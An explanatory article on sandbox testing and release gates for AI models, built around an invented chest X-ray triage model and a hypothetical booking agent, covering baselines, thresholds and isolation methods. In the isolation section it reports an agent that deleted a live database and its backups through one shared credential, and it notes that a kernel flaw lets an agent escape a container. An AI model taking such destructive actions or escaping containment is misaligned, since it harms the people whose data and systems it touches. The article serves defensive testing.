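# Testing AI Models in a Sandbox Before Release: Stress Tests, Baselines and Release Gates

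## What sandbox testing before release involves

Sandbox testing means running a new AI model in a closed, monitored environment before anyone relies on its outputs. Testers give the model both ordinary and deliberately difficult inputs, record what it does, and compare the results with a standard they set beforehand. If the model meets the standard, it goes into use; otherwise, the older system stays in use.

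Developers test a machine-learning model before release because nobody can check it just by reading it. In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules and another can review them line by line, but a machine-learning model draws its rules from data. *Test & Evaluation Best Practices for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Chandrasekaran, Cody and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often cannot interpret these rules, and that for many test inputs nobody knows the right answer in advance. Testers therefore have to run the model on many inputs and count its mistakes. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) treats this work as a separate stage, called model verification, between training and deployment.

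### An invented example: urgent chest X-rays

A hypothetical hospital group uses a model at four hospitals to flag the chest X-rays a radiologist should look at first. The group wants to replace the model with an updated version. The updated version is the *candidate*, the version proposed for release. The current version is the *incumbent*, which stays in use if the group blocks the candidate.

Two numbers describe how well the incumbent works:

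- Sensitivity = urgent X-rays that the model flags ÷ all urgent X-rays = 0.90
- Specificity = non-urgent X-rays that the model leaves unflagged ÷ all non-urgent X-rays = 0.85

Out of every 100 urgent X-rays, the incumbent flags 90 and misses 10. Out of every 100 non-urgent ones, it flags 15 and leaves 85 alone. Neither sensitivity nor specificity means much alone, because a model that flagged every X-ray would have a sensitivity of 1.00 and a specificity of 0 but would be useless for deciding whom to look at first.

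The group will accept a small loss of sensitivity in exchange for other improvements, but no more than 0.03 at each hospital. It judges the candidate against a *baseline*, which here is the incumbent's performance. The *tolerance* is the largest loss against that baseline the group will accept, and it is fixed before testing. Where the incumbent's sensitivity is 0.90, the candidate needs at least 0.87. Although 0.03 is small relative to 0.90, losing that much would raise the number of missed cases by 30 percent, from 10 to 13 per 100 urgent X-rays.

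The words "at each hospital" matter too, because an average can hide a decline at one hospital. Suppose the candidate reached a sensitivity of 0.95 at three hospitals and 0.80 at the fourth. If all four see equal numbers of urgent cases, the average is 0.9125, which beats the incumbent, even though misses at the fourth hospital have doubled. Each hospital is a *slice*, a predefined part of the data that testers score separately. *The ML Test Score* (Breck, Cai and colleagues), a checklist from Google engineers, gives a starker example, in which overall accuracy improves by 1% but accuracy for one country drops by 50%. In the engineers' experience, such problems often come from training data that was lost or arrived late.

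### The procedure from end to end

Before running any tests, the group writes down which scores count, on which slices, and what value each result has to reach, called the *threshold*. A threshold can be absolute or relative, and Breck and colleagues suggest using both. For example, the error on a slice must stay below 5% and must also change by less than 1% compared with the previous release. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) puts all of these choices in the first stage of a five-stage release procedure. They come first because a team that already knows its candidate lost 0.04 at one hospital can usually find a reason to accept the loss.

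Next, the group isolates the candidate. The candidate receives copies of archived X-rays, and its flags go into a log instead of the radiologists' worklist, so a mistake harms nobody. The copies must resemble the X-rays the model will process in clinical use. According to the eCQI Resource Center's *Sandbox* entry, in a US government glossary for health software, a sandbox for clinical decision support needs enough realistic data to mimic how the application functions in the clinical system. Some of the archive must also be kept from the developers. The group reserves these images, called the certification data, for the release decision and does not use them to build or choose the candidate.

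Testers then run the candidate on ordinary images to see how it would perform in normal use. Next, they run stress tests, in which they deliberately make the inputs or conditions worse. For the X-ray model, they might add blur or use images from a scanner that none of the four hospitals had when the developers collected their data. They might also alter images to fool the model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe such adversarial inputs as natural inputs changed so slightly that the changes are hard to detect. Only the stress tests would reveal that a candidate that matches the incumbent on clean images does much worse on blurred ones.

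Testers run the incumbent model on the same images, because a gap between scores on different batches might only mean that one batch was easier. Zhang and colleagues therefore compare the models example by example and keep the paired results. A human reader's performance or a fixed minimum score can also serve as a baseline. Breck and colleagues recommend regular comparison with a very simple model, such as a linear one with few inputs. A complicated model that barely beats the simple one may not be worth maintaining.

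A *release gate* is the rule that lets a candidate through or blocks it, together with the mechanism that enforces the rule. The mechanism matters because a threshold in a policy document does not stop an engineer who is in a hurry. Breck and colleagues want an automated system to inspect every new model before it receives real traffic and either "bless" or "veto" it. In Zhang and colleagues' procedure, if a candidate fails the test, the incumbent stays in place unchanged and the attempt ends. The team may repair the candidate, but the repaired version counts as a new attempt and needs new data, unless the team planned a valid series of tests in advance. New data is needed because the failure has taught the team something about the old certification images, so a pass on the second try would be weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

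Breck and colleagues advise giving a candidate that passes a small fraction of traffic first and increasing the share while it behaves well. They also want operators to practise returning to the previous version when there is no emergency. They recommend these steps because no amount of offline testing can guarantee good performance in live use, where conditions keep changing.

*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a recent release gate for a small language model that trains on tasks it proposes itself. A candidate must pass four checks, each on material it did not train on. To limit forgetting, one check allows accuracy on each earlier release's reserved test suite to fall by at most 0.05. Another requires the software that delivers the model to users to report the candidate's digital fingerprint and to give answers that agree with those from testing on at least 75% of up to eight tasks.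 Because six matches out of eight are enough, this check would probably catch a server that had loaded the wrong model, but it would miss most subtler faults. If a release later performs poorly, a rollback command restores its parent version.

### Two ways for a gate to fail

A release gate is based on only a sample of a model's behavior, so it will sometimes be wrong. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) distinguishes two errors: a *false release*, in which the gate clears a model that violates the requirement, and a *false block*, in which it rejects a model that meets it.

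Bad luck alone can lead the hospital group to release a bad model or block a good one. Suppose the candidate's true sensitivity at one hospital is 0.84, below the required 0.87, but the test images happen to be easy and it scores 0.89. A gate based only on the measured score would release it, and the model would miss more cases than the requirement allows. Now suppose the true value is 0.90, but a hard batch of images brings the score down to 0.86. The same gate would block a good model. The harm from this second error is harder to see because nobody counts the patients whom a better model would have helped.

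A stricter gate reduces false releases but adds false blocks, sometimes a great many. Pollanen gives an example in which a good candidate wrongly fails any single test 5% of the time and a flawed candidate wrongly passes 30% of the time. With 20 tests that err independently, a gate that requires all 20 passes releases only 36% of good candidates. A gate that requires at least 15 releases nearly all of them, and only about one in 23,000 flawed candidates. These figures are calculated from assumed error rates, and the results are much worse when tests tend to err together.

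The hospital group cannot use the lenient version, however. The 20 tests in that calculation are all noisy measurements of one quality, and Pollanen warns that the rule does not justify waiving requirements that are each mandatory. The group's limits are mandatory because passing at three hospitals does not protect patients at the fourth. To make fewer errors of both kinds, the group has to measure more precisely, which mostly means testing on more images from each hospital.

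### Where the method and the name come from

The parts of this procedure developed separately. In computer security, *Efficient Software-Based Fault Isolation* (Wahbe, Lucco and colleagues, 1993) confined distrusted software to its own section of a program's memory, and *A systematic analysis of the science of sandboxing* credits Wahbe with popularising the word "sandbox" for this. The gates come from software engineering. *The Deployment Pipeline* (Farley, 2007) described release candidates moving through a series of gates, with an automated system that refused to deploy any candidate that had failed its acceptance tests. A decade later, Breck and colleagues adapted such methods to machine learning in a list of 28 tests and monitoring practices. They surveyed several dozen teams at Google and found that no single test was used by more than 80% of them. Financial regulation gave "sandbox"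 another meaning. *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), a report by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, proposed a "safe space" for trying new financial products.

### Different things called "sandbox"

Because of this mixed ancestry, two organisations can both say they tested a model "in a sandbox" and mean quite different things.

In security, a sandbox is an isolated execution environment. The *Sandbox* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a restricted environment that prevents potentially malicious software from accessing any system resources it isn't authorised to use. In such a sandbox, the candidate X-ray model could not, for instance, write to patient records. This isolation establishes whether the model stayed within its limits, but not whether its flags were correct.

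A simulator is an artificial world that responds to a system's actions. It makes thousands of repeatable trials practical to run, but it can miss faults that depend on something the artificial world leaves out. *AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot controller that passes a large simulated test suite and then makes unsafe contact on a real robot. The simulator had modelled an idealised gripper and a clock without jitter, and either simplification could have hidden the fault.

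A digital twin is a virtual representation of one particular physical thing, connected to it by a flow of data. A twin of a radiology department, fed data from its actual queues, could show how a candidate model's flags would reorder the day's work. The data connection makes the twin informative, but it also gives attackers another way in.

Singh and colleagues compare these with several neighbouring kinds of test set-up. The table condenses their comparison.

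| Kind | What it is | What it can show | What it cannot show alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Fixed task, data set and scoring method | How systems compare on one narrow property | Safety in use, or behaviour outside the test's rules |
| Simulator | Artificial environment in which a system acts | Behaviour across many repeatable variations, at low risk | Real-world behaviour, without calibration and evidence that results carry over |
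| Testbed | Experimental equipment for one class of systems | Repeatable results under stated conditions | Behaviour with other hardware, software or workloads |
| Cyber range | Contained network for attack and defence exercises | How attacks unfold and what defenders can observe | Physical safety, unless the exercise includes physical effects |
| Digital twin | Virtual representation with a data link to a physical asset | How the asset behaves over its life, with replays and what-if analyses | Safety of deployment |
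| Hardware- or software-in-the-loop rig | Real devices or production code in a simulated setting | Whether code, devices and timing work together | Behaviour in the field, without wider coverage of conditions |
| Regulatory sandbox | Supervised legal framework for limited trials | What regulators and firms learned, and which process they followed | Technical validity, safety, or legal compliance beyond what the law and evidence support |
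| AI sandbox | Bounded test environment with monitoring, controls and records | Results with their limits and assumptions attached | Anything outside the conditions that testers modelled and measured |

The last row comes closest to what a release gate needs. Singh and colleagues define it broadly enough to include supervised real-world trials, but a stricter definition, in which the model's outputs never reach the outside world, fits the X-ray test better because that test is meant to find the model's mistakes before they affect patients.

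Unlike sandbox testing before release, a regulatory sandbox involves trials in the real market. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* describes its scheme as testing "in a live market environment" with safeguards. In one example, a firm offers automated financial advice to a limited number of real consumers, and human advisers review each recommendation before any transaction goes through. The FCA's 2015 report used a separate name, "virtual sandbox", for trials that stay out of the real market, such as those using public data.

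Regulatory sandboxes began in British finance in 2016, according to Marcelin's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), and have since spread well beyond it. *Article 57* of the EU AI Act now requires every member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027. Such a scheme may include technical tests of the model, or it may consist largely of legal guidance and paperwork. According to Singh and colleagues, the typical misreading is to take a firm's participation as proof that somebody validated its technology.

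## Setting the release requirement, the baseline and the thresholds

The hospital group has to replace "good enough to release", which a tester can't measure, with a statement that the results could prove wrong. The statement must name the property to measure, the test conditions, the patients, the slices and the uncertainty the group will tolerate. Teams often skip this step, and *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (2026) makes that complaint about evaluations of every kind, from automated benchmarks to red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

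### Turning "good enough" into a testable claim

The choice of property to measure can decide the outcome before any testing. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) discusses an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with "99.8% accuracy". Melanoma is so rare that a program that always answers "no melanoma" could score about as well. The X-ray test has the same problem. If 10 of every 100 X-rays are urgent, a model that never flags any is right 90% of the time. The incumbent correctly classifies 9 of the 10 urgent X-rays and 76.5 of the 90 others, so its accuracy is only 85.5%. The group therefore sets separate requirements for sensitivity and specificity.

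The population matters just as much. Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, tested a commercial product for detecting pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, on emergency and intensive-care patients X-rayed lying down. The software found 61% of pneumothoraces overall, 97% of the large ones and 45% of the small ones, and it did worse when the patient's body was rotated. A different product that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in 2024 had a reported sensitivity of 95% for pneumothorax (FDA, 2024). These figures don't show which product is better, because the patients differed too. A sensitivity figure should be reported with the patient group, the size of the pneumothoraces and the patients' position during the X-ray.

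The group defines slices for the differences it doesn't want an average to hide. Each extra slice requires more data. Four hospitals and two patient positions make eight slices, and adding three makes of scanner brings the total to 24, some with hardly any urgent cases. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that balancing a test set on one trait at a time can still leave combinations of traits poorly measured. They also note that when one patient contributes several images, splitting the data by patient gives a better idea of performance on new patients.

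### From sandbox result to deployment claim

Singh and colleagues propose writing such claims as two separate statements. The first is the experimental result that in sandbox S, under assumptions Λ and with stated interventions and measurements, system U had property P over the tests actually run, with uncertainty Q. The second is the deployment claim D, which is what people want to know. The experiment supports D only as far as the assumptions justify it.

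For the hospital group, P might be "sensitivity of at least 0.87 on archived X-rays from each hospital", and D might be "the candidate will miss no more than 13 in 100 urgent cases at each hospital next year". Inferring D from P requires six kinds of assumption. The right-hand column gives examples from the X-ray test.

| Assumption | What it covers | X-ray example |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | Whether the sandbox reproduces the features of real use that matter | Archived copies have the same resolution and compression as live images |
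| Coverage | Which events and attackers the tests included | The tests include X-rays from portable machines |
| Observability | What the monitoring cannot detect | The log also lists images that the model failed to process |
| Containment | How much harm the test itself could do | Test flags cannot reach the radiologists' worklist |
| Transfer | Why the results should hold in the target setting | Next year's patients and scanners resemble those in the archive |
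| Governance | Who reviews the records, and how they enter the decision | Someone outside the development team reviews the log |

To judge how much a deployment claim can bear, Singh and colleagues grade its evidence on fifteen dimensions, among them timing, reproducibility and proof that simulated results carry over to reality. The grades run from Absent through Weak and Moderate to Strong, and evidence too unclear to grade counts as Absent. A dimension is necessary if its failure alone would invalidate the argument. The claim then gets the lowest grade among its necessary dimensions:

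L(D) = min e(d), taken over every dimension d that D needs

where e(d) is the grade for dimension d. This is the weakest-link rule.

One of the four worked cases concerns CARLA, a driving simulator. A planning system completes most of its simulated drives, and somebody concludes that it is safe on city streets. Control over the scenarios is Strong, but the match between simulated and real sensors and surroundings is only Moderate. Nobody has measured the timing of the real hardware or compared the simulation with road driving, so timing and transfer are both Weak, and so is the safety claim. Running a million more simulated drives would not raise its grade. Fixing the timing alone would not raise it either, because transfer would still be Weak. Even if both were Strong, the sensor evidence would limit the claim to Moderate. The team can immediately make the narrower claim that the system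 handled the recorded set of simulated drives, which can be graded Strong if the records are complete.

The rule limits overclaiming but does not give a probability of safety. Singh and colleagues say that even a full row of Strong grades would not prove the evidence sufficient, since faults can arise from combinations. The rule also depends heavily on who lists the necessary dimensions, because leaving out an embarrassing one raises the grade. They therefore require the list to follow from an analysis of hazards and threats, and they don't allow anyone to drop a dimension because its grade is inconvenient. People can still disagree about the list, but a reviewer can see what was left out.

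### Four baselines and what each one hides

**The incumbent** is the natural comparison for an update, because the practical choice is usually between the new version and the old one. But this comparison doesn't show how good the old version was, and a candidate that only matches a poor incumbent is also poor.

Comparing each version only with the one before also hides slow decline. With a tolerance of 0.03, sensitivity could fall from 0.90 to 0.87, then 0.84, then 0.81, and every version would pass. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this problem "bio-creep", a term borrowed from drug trials. Their rule seems stricter, since an update may lose no more than 0.05 on any measure and must improve at least one. In one simulation, updates alternated between losing 0.025 on sensitivity while gaining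 0.0125 on specificity and doing the reverse, so every pair of updates left both measures 0.0125 lower. When the simulated gate compared each update only with the last approved model, both measures ended well below where they began.

Comparing every candidate with the original model creates a different problem: once the product has improved, an update can be much worse than the current version and still beat the original. In a simulation where proposed models got better and worse in turn, this policy performed much like approving every update. Feng and colleagues instead require a candidate to be acceptable compared with every previously approved model, which controlled the decline in their simulations.

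**Human performance, or standard care,** ties the requirement to what patients would otherwise get, but it is hard to decide which humans to use as the baseline. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists' sensitivity on chest X-rays, depending on experience and the condition. In the study by Nakamura and colleagues, the software found 61% of pneumothoraces, more than residents working alone (47%) but fewer than experts (66%). With the software's help, the residents found 57%. For a tool that people use alongside their own judgement, that improvement matters more than how the software or the residents score alone.

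A human baseline needs its own description. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks from AI, asks for the number of participants, their qualifications, how the testers recruited them and any differences between the participants' test and the model's. The required performance also depends on the model's job. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that a system replacing dermatologists' check-ups should outperform dermatologists, while one that supplements visits to a general practitioner might not need to perform as well.

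**A simple method**, such as the linear model that Breck and colleagues recommend, can show when a metric makes a candidate look better than it is, as the never-flag rule did above. A candidate can be rejected for failing to beat this baseline, but success should rarely be enough for release, because the simple method may just be weak.

**A fixed minimum** stays the same when the incumbent gets worse. *Utilizing ChatGPT for Curriculum Learning* gives the goals for many FDA-approved devices as sensitivity and specificity above 0.8 and an AUC of at least 0.95. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. A candidate can meet a fixed minimum and still be much worse than the incumbent. If the incumbent's sensitivity is 0.95, a candidate at 0.82 meets the sensitivity goal but misses more than three times as many positive cases.

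It also matters whether a minimum applies to the measured score or to the lower end of its confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data. For one chest X-ray device, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval had to exceed 0.8, according to a copy of the FDA summary published by Innolitics, a medical-software company. A score of 0.82 on 100 positive cases has an interval reaching down to about 0.74, so it would meet a minimum of 0.8 for the measured score but fail the device's criterion.

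The hospital group uses the incumbent and a fixed minimum together, since each catches what the other lets through.

### Where the thresholds come from

Laws usually require a threshold without setting one. The EU AI Act, as quoted on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires providers to test high-risk systems before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". Another article of the Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found no adopted standard, guideline or case law that specifies what level is appropriate, and they doubt that one number could work for such different uses. The US rules for X-ray triage software, which Innolitics also reproduces, are more specific about reporting. They require results with their statistical uncertainty and separate analyses by factors such as disease stage and imaging equipment.

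Clinical or business consequences give a threshold more directly, because they start from what happens to people. The World Health Organization publishes target product profiles, which set out what a new medical test should achieve. In Kohli, Korobitsyn and colleagues (2025), *WHO target product profile for TB detection at peripheral settings*, modelling suggested that an easily accessible tuberculosis test could be less accurate and still find as many cases as current care, or more. For example, if 1,000 people have the disease, a test with a sensitivity of 0.90 that reaches 500 of them finds 450 cases, while a test with a sensitivity of 0.70 that reaches 800 finds 560. The lower threshold is better for the population, but not for a patient who could have had the more accurate test. Profiles also need updating as technology changes. WHO (2025) replaced its 2014 profiles for tuberculosis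 screening after a decade in which software for reading chest X-rays became available.

Past variation helps to set a tolerance wide enough that normal fluctuations don't exceed it. If the incumbent's measured sensitivity at one hospital has moved between 0.88 and 0.92 from month to month, a tolerance of 0.005 will mostly flag noise. But past variation doesn't show how much variation is acceptable, so a service's erratic results should not justify a wide tolerance.

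The relative cost of the two errors answers a different question, which is how strong the evidence must be before release. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, derives the answer from standard decision theory. Suppose the candidate is either unsafe or acceptable. Three quantities are needed:

- L, the loss ratio: the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay.
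- O, the prior odds: the probability that the candidate is unsafe divided by the probability that it is acceptable, before the test.
- Λ, the likelihood ratio: the probability of the test result if the candidate is unsafe, divided by its probability if the candidate is acceptable.

Releasing is the better bet when its expected cost is no higher than that of delay:

P(unsafe | result) × cost of unsafe release ≤ P(acceptable | result) × cost of delay

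Dividing both sides by P(acceptable | result) and by the cost of unsafe release leaves the odds after the test on the left and 1/L on the right. By Bayes' rule, the odds after the test are O × Λ. So the group should release only if O × Λ ≤ 1/L, or

Λ ≤ τ, where τ = 1/(L × O)

If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a delay and the prior odds that the candidate is unsafe are even, then L = 100, O = 1 and τ = 0.01. To justify release, the result must be at least 100 times as probable from an acceptable candidate as from an unsafe one. If one in five earlier candidates turned out to be unsafe, the prior odds are 1 to 4 and τ rises to 0.04. If a team has good reason to distrust the candidate and sets the odds at 4 to 1, τ falls to 0.0025.

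The X-ray numbers show how demanding this is. Take 0.84 as the unsafe sensitivity and 0.90 as the acceptable one, and suppose the candidate flags 90 of 100 urgent X-rays. Then

Λ = (0.84/0.90)⁹⁰ × (0.16/0.10)¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

which is far from 0.01, even though the score is exactly what a good candidate would get. At the same success rate, the group would need a little over 300 urgent X-rays.

A developer who feels confident can put low prior odds into the formula and make the test easier to pass, which is why Kaur wants L and O published alongside τ. More fundamentally, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that any ratio like L assumes one can weigh a patient's death against the efficiency of a health system, which some ethicists reject. But a gate has to trade off the two errors somehow, and a written ratio at least gives critics something specific to dispute.

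### Fixing the numbers before the results arrive

A team that has seen its results can redraw the slices until the candidate passes. The candidate with a sensitivity of 0.95 at three hospitals and 0.80 at the fourth should fail. But if the team combines the third and fourth hospitals into one "region", and they have equal numbers of urgent cases, the combined sensitivity is 0.875 and the candidate passes. The new slice might sound sensible. It would have been a questionable choice even before the test, but the team could not have made it in response to the failure.

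The same applies to the cut-off at which a model's score becomes a flag. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* used the cut-off of 50 out of 100 that the manufacturer had set before the study, and did not tune it on the study's 920 patients. Tuning it on those patients would have made the software look better than it was likely to be on new ones.

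*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a release gate for systems that answer questions from a company's documents. The gate keeps its thresholds, tolerances and weights in a versioned profile and saves a copy with each run, so a reviewer can reconstruct the decision and see whether anyone has since changed a limit. The default tolerance is 0.03, which consultants can adjust for each client. The weights apply to slices of the test set, and they matter because test sets often contain extra critical cases, so an average over the test set can differ from an average over real use.

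The hospital group's own profile, dated and signed before the candidate runs, might look like this. All the values are invented.

| Item | Requirement, version 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Population | Adult chest X-rays from the past 12 months, including patients lying down, split by patient |
| Slices | Each of the four hospitals, scored separately |
| Baseline | The incumbent, run on the same images |
| Sensitivity | No more than 0.03 below the incumbent, and never below 0.85 |
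| Specificity | No more than 0.02 below the incumbent, and never below 0.80 |
| Under stress | Sensitivity of at least 0.80 and specificity of at least 0.75 at each preset level of blur and noise |
| Uncertainty | The 95% confidence interval, and not just the measured score, must clear each limit |
| Rare, serious failures | Evidence must reach τ = 0.01, from L = 100 and O = 1 |

The floor of 0.85 stops the creep described earlier. If the group releases a candidate at 0.87, the tolerance alone would let the next one fall to 0.84, but the floor would block it.

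The stress limits are fixed minimums for a similar reason. Suppose blur cuts the incumbent's sensitivity to 0.60. A candidate with a sensitivity of 0.58 would be within tolerance of the incumbent but would miss 42 of every 100 urgent cases. A minimum of 0.80 still allows twice as many misses as the incumbent makes on clean images. The group accepts this only because radiologists eventually read every X-ray, whether or not the model flags it.

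The profile also needs a rule for missing results. If one hospital cannot supply its images, the model might still pass comfortably at the other three, and the team might be tempted to release it. Zeloni and colleagues give missing evidence its own outcome, "not evaluable", which can lead to human review but never to automatic release.

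## Building the isolated test environment

With its requirements signed, the hospital group needs somewhere to run the candidate. Most of the design choices below trade isolation against realism.

### The eight parts of a sandbox

Singh and colleagues describe a sandbox as having eight parts, S = (U, E, B, C, M, I, A, R). The table applies these parts to the X-ray candidate and to a second invented system, a booking agent. The agent is a language model that reads patients' emails and moves their appointments by calling software tools, so its mistakes take effect without anyone acting on them.

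| Part | X-ray candidate | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| System under test (U) | The model, its image preparation and its cut-off for a flag | The model, its instructions, its tools and the program that runs them |
| Environment model (E) | Archived X-rays, arriving in their original order | A copy of the calendar and mailbox, filled with invented patients |
| Boundary (B) | No connection to the worklist or patient records | A separate machine with no route to the real calendar or mailbox |
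| Controllable inputs (C) | The choice of images, and the amount of blur and noise | The emails, including contradictory ones, and faults such as a calendar that stops responding |
| Monitors (M) | A log of each image, score, flag and processing time | A log of each tool call and of every change to the calendar |
| Interventions (I) | An automatic stop when images fail to load | A limit on the number of actions, and an off switch outside the agent's machine |
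| Preserved evidence (A) | Model version, image list, log and signed profile | The same kinds of record, plus copies of the calendar before and after |
| Residual risk (R) | Scanners missing from the archive, and radiologists' reactions to flags | Real patients' replies, and harm from a missed appointment |

The system under test usually includes more than the model. An agent also needs a harness, the program that gives the model its instructions, carries out its tool calls and controls when the run ends. *Position* (2026), a critique of coding benchmarks, reports score differences of 20 percentage points or more between harnesses on the same tasks, about as much as between one generation of models and the next. A team that tests the booking agent's model in one harness and releases it in another has therefore not tested the product it releases.

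Gaps in the preserved evidence can ruin a test that otherwise went well. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a warehouse robot on a test stand grips a contained load, and a safety relay trips if the contact force leaves the permitted range. If nobody keeps the gripper's calibration file, even a complete record of the forces may not show that the contact was safe. The X-ray log would have a similar gap if it listed the flags without the cut-off that produced them.

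### Levels of isolation

How well a sandbox's boundary holds depends largely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls access to files, memory and hardware. *SideKernel* (2026) separates isolation methods that share the host computer's kernel from those that give each program its own kernel. It also lists methods that rely on limits built into a programming language.

Process limits are the lightest option. The operating system restricts what a program can do, such as which files it may open or which network addresses it may contact. One such tool, *Sandlock* (2026), is designed to start in under 10 milliseconds, which suits a script that runs for only 50 milliseconds. The program still shares a kernel with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in that kernel can undo the restrictions.

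A container gives the program its own files and its own view of the machine, but it shares the host's kernel. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) warns that a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape, and recommends stronger isolation for agents that run code they have written. One option is gVisor, which places a second kernel, running as an ordinary program, between the container and the host's kernel. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare deployment where gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection. Nobody would notice that delay, because the models took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to answer. Programs that call the kernel constantly slow down more.

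A virtual machine has its own kernel. To reach the host, a program would have to get through the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. Singh and colleagues list the remaining risks as hypervisor flaws, configuration mistakes and leaks through shared hardware. A container is probably enough for the X-ray candidate, which only scores images. A virtual machine is the better choice for the booking agent if it can write and run code.

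The group also has to limit the agent's network access, credentials and data. If the agent has the password to the real mailbox, it could email real patients even from inside a perfectly isolated virtual machine, because the mail system would accept its messages.

Blocking network access protects the test results as well as outside systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) points out that a candidate with open access might pass only because a remote store happened to hold a file it needed. Where a task depends on an online service, testers can supply a controlled substitute or record the service's version and responses. If the model runs on a vendor's servers, the connection to those servers has to stay open, and any data the test sends through it leaves the hospital.

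Dummy credentials are passwords and keys that work only on test systems. They limit which systems a mistake can affect, provided they cannot be exchanged for real ones. Jarmak describes an incident in which an agent deleted a live database and then its backups because one credential gave access to both. Reviewers therefore have to trace each credential to every service that might act for whoever holds it, including any that can issue new credentials.

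Copied patient data keeps the difficult details of real cases, but it can leak. Making the copy read-only doesn't prevent this, since the model can still repeat the data in its output. Even with names removed, someone may still identify a patient by combining the remaining details with other records. Synthetic data reduces the privacy risk, but its makers may leave out the oddities that cause trouble in practice.

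A boundary shown on a diagram may not be enforced in the actual system, so Jarmak recommends testing both what it blocks and what it allows. From inside the sandbox, a tester tries to write to the radiologists' worklist and checks that the worklist system rejects the attempt. The tester then confirms that permitted actions still work, since a sandbox that blocked everything would also block the flags. The group should repeat both checks after any change to roles, permissions or tools.

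### Adding realism in stages

Each of these measures removes part of the real environment from the test. Singh and colleagues give the example of an agent that does well on WebArena and ToolSandbox, two test environments with substitute websites and tools. Even excellent records from these tests would not show that permission controls would contain the agent on real accounts. Under the weakest-link rule, the evidence for "safe on real accounts" is Absent, however high the agent scores. The tests do support the narrower claim that the agent completes tasks with the powers it had in the sandbox.

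Testers usually add realistic conditions to the isolated environment one at a time. The stages and risks in the table below come from Singh and colleagues, and the X-ray examples are invented.

| Stage | Assumption it relaxes | X-ray example | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline data | None yet: inputs and scoring stay fixed | The candidate scores archived images | Little, apart from leaks of the data |
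| Simulation | The model's outputs do not affect what happens next | Flags reorder a simulated reading queue | The simulated queue may behave unlike a real one |
| Software-in-the-loop | Test software behaves like the software in use | The hospital's own image-routing program feeds the candidate | A hidden connection to the live network |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | Real devices add no delays or faults | A real scanner sends images of a test object | Damage to equipment |
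| Supervised trial | Test conditions match daily work | The candidate processes live images under supervision | Harm to patients and loss of privacy |

A supervised trial can begin as a shadow run, in which the candidate processes live images but nobody uses its flags. The earlier stages are still needed, because a field trial may never reproduce a rare software fault that nobody logged. But a simulation can't show how quickly a physical relay responds, and how closely simulated results match real ones is a separate empirical question.

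A delayed message can corrupt the state of a simulated robot, but on real hardware it can move a powered arm. Singh and colleagues therefore want emergency stops that work independently of the learned controller. A stop command gives no protection if it is stuck in a blocked queue with other messages. Before moving from simulation to hardware, testers should send late and outdated commands, time the stop, and check that a restart doesn't silently restore the controller's permissions.

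### A worked design from telecommunications

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, has standardised a sandbox for mobile networks in Recommendation Y.3181, *Architectural framework for machine learning sandbox in future networks including IMT-2020* (2022). IMT-2020 is the ITU's name for 5G. A model that learns by trying out settings on a live network can make the service worse, and several such models can compete for the same resources.

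ITU's July 2022 draft of the Recommendation contains 26 requirements and places an "orchestrator" outside the sandbox to direct the test. For a model that steers phone traffic, the test would go roughly like this:

1. The orchestrator asks which network simulators are available and what each can do. A human operator chooses a configuration.
2. A "simulation designer" works out what the test needs, and a "simulation composer" installs and connects the parts.
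3. The sandbox runs sanity checks on the simulated network. A failed 4G module doesn't matter if the test concerns only Wi-Fi.
4. The simulated network produces data, the model analyses it, and a plug-in applies the model's output to the simulated network. The orchestrator controls the order of these operations, so the model's decisions take effect at the right moment.
5. A "post-processor" turns the raw logs into a report. The result may be a plain OK or not OK, a reliability percentage or a set of performance figures.

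A monitoring agent tracks both the model and the simulators throughout, and can report the simulators' health as green, yellow, orange or red. Without this check, the operator might blame the model for a fault in the simulator. The sandbox must also be able to test several models at once and measure their combined effect on the network, which separate tests would miss.

The draft is weaker on isolation. It has twenty mandatory requirements and six recommendations, and isolating test pipelines from each other is only a recommendation. An operator could therefore claim conformance without isolating them, although a security clause requires protection against unauthorised access and data leaks. The draft also sets no pass mark for models, so an operator would still need a profile like the hospital group's.

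### Rules for a valid run

Even a well-built sandbox can give a worthless result if the conditions change between runs. Jarmak lists what testers should hold fixed: the model version, its text-generation settings, the exact prompts, the task and its starting files, the tools and their permissions, the harness, and the evaluator that scores the output. *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that manage computer infrastructure, excludes vendors' automatic model routers because they can switch models without notice.

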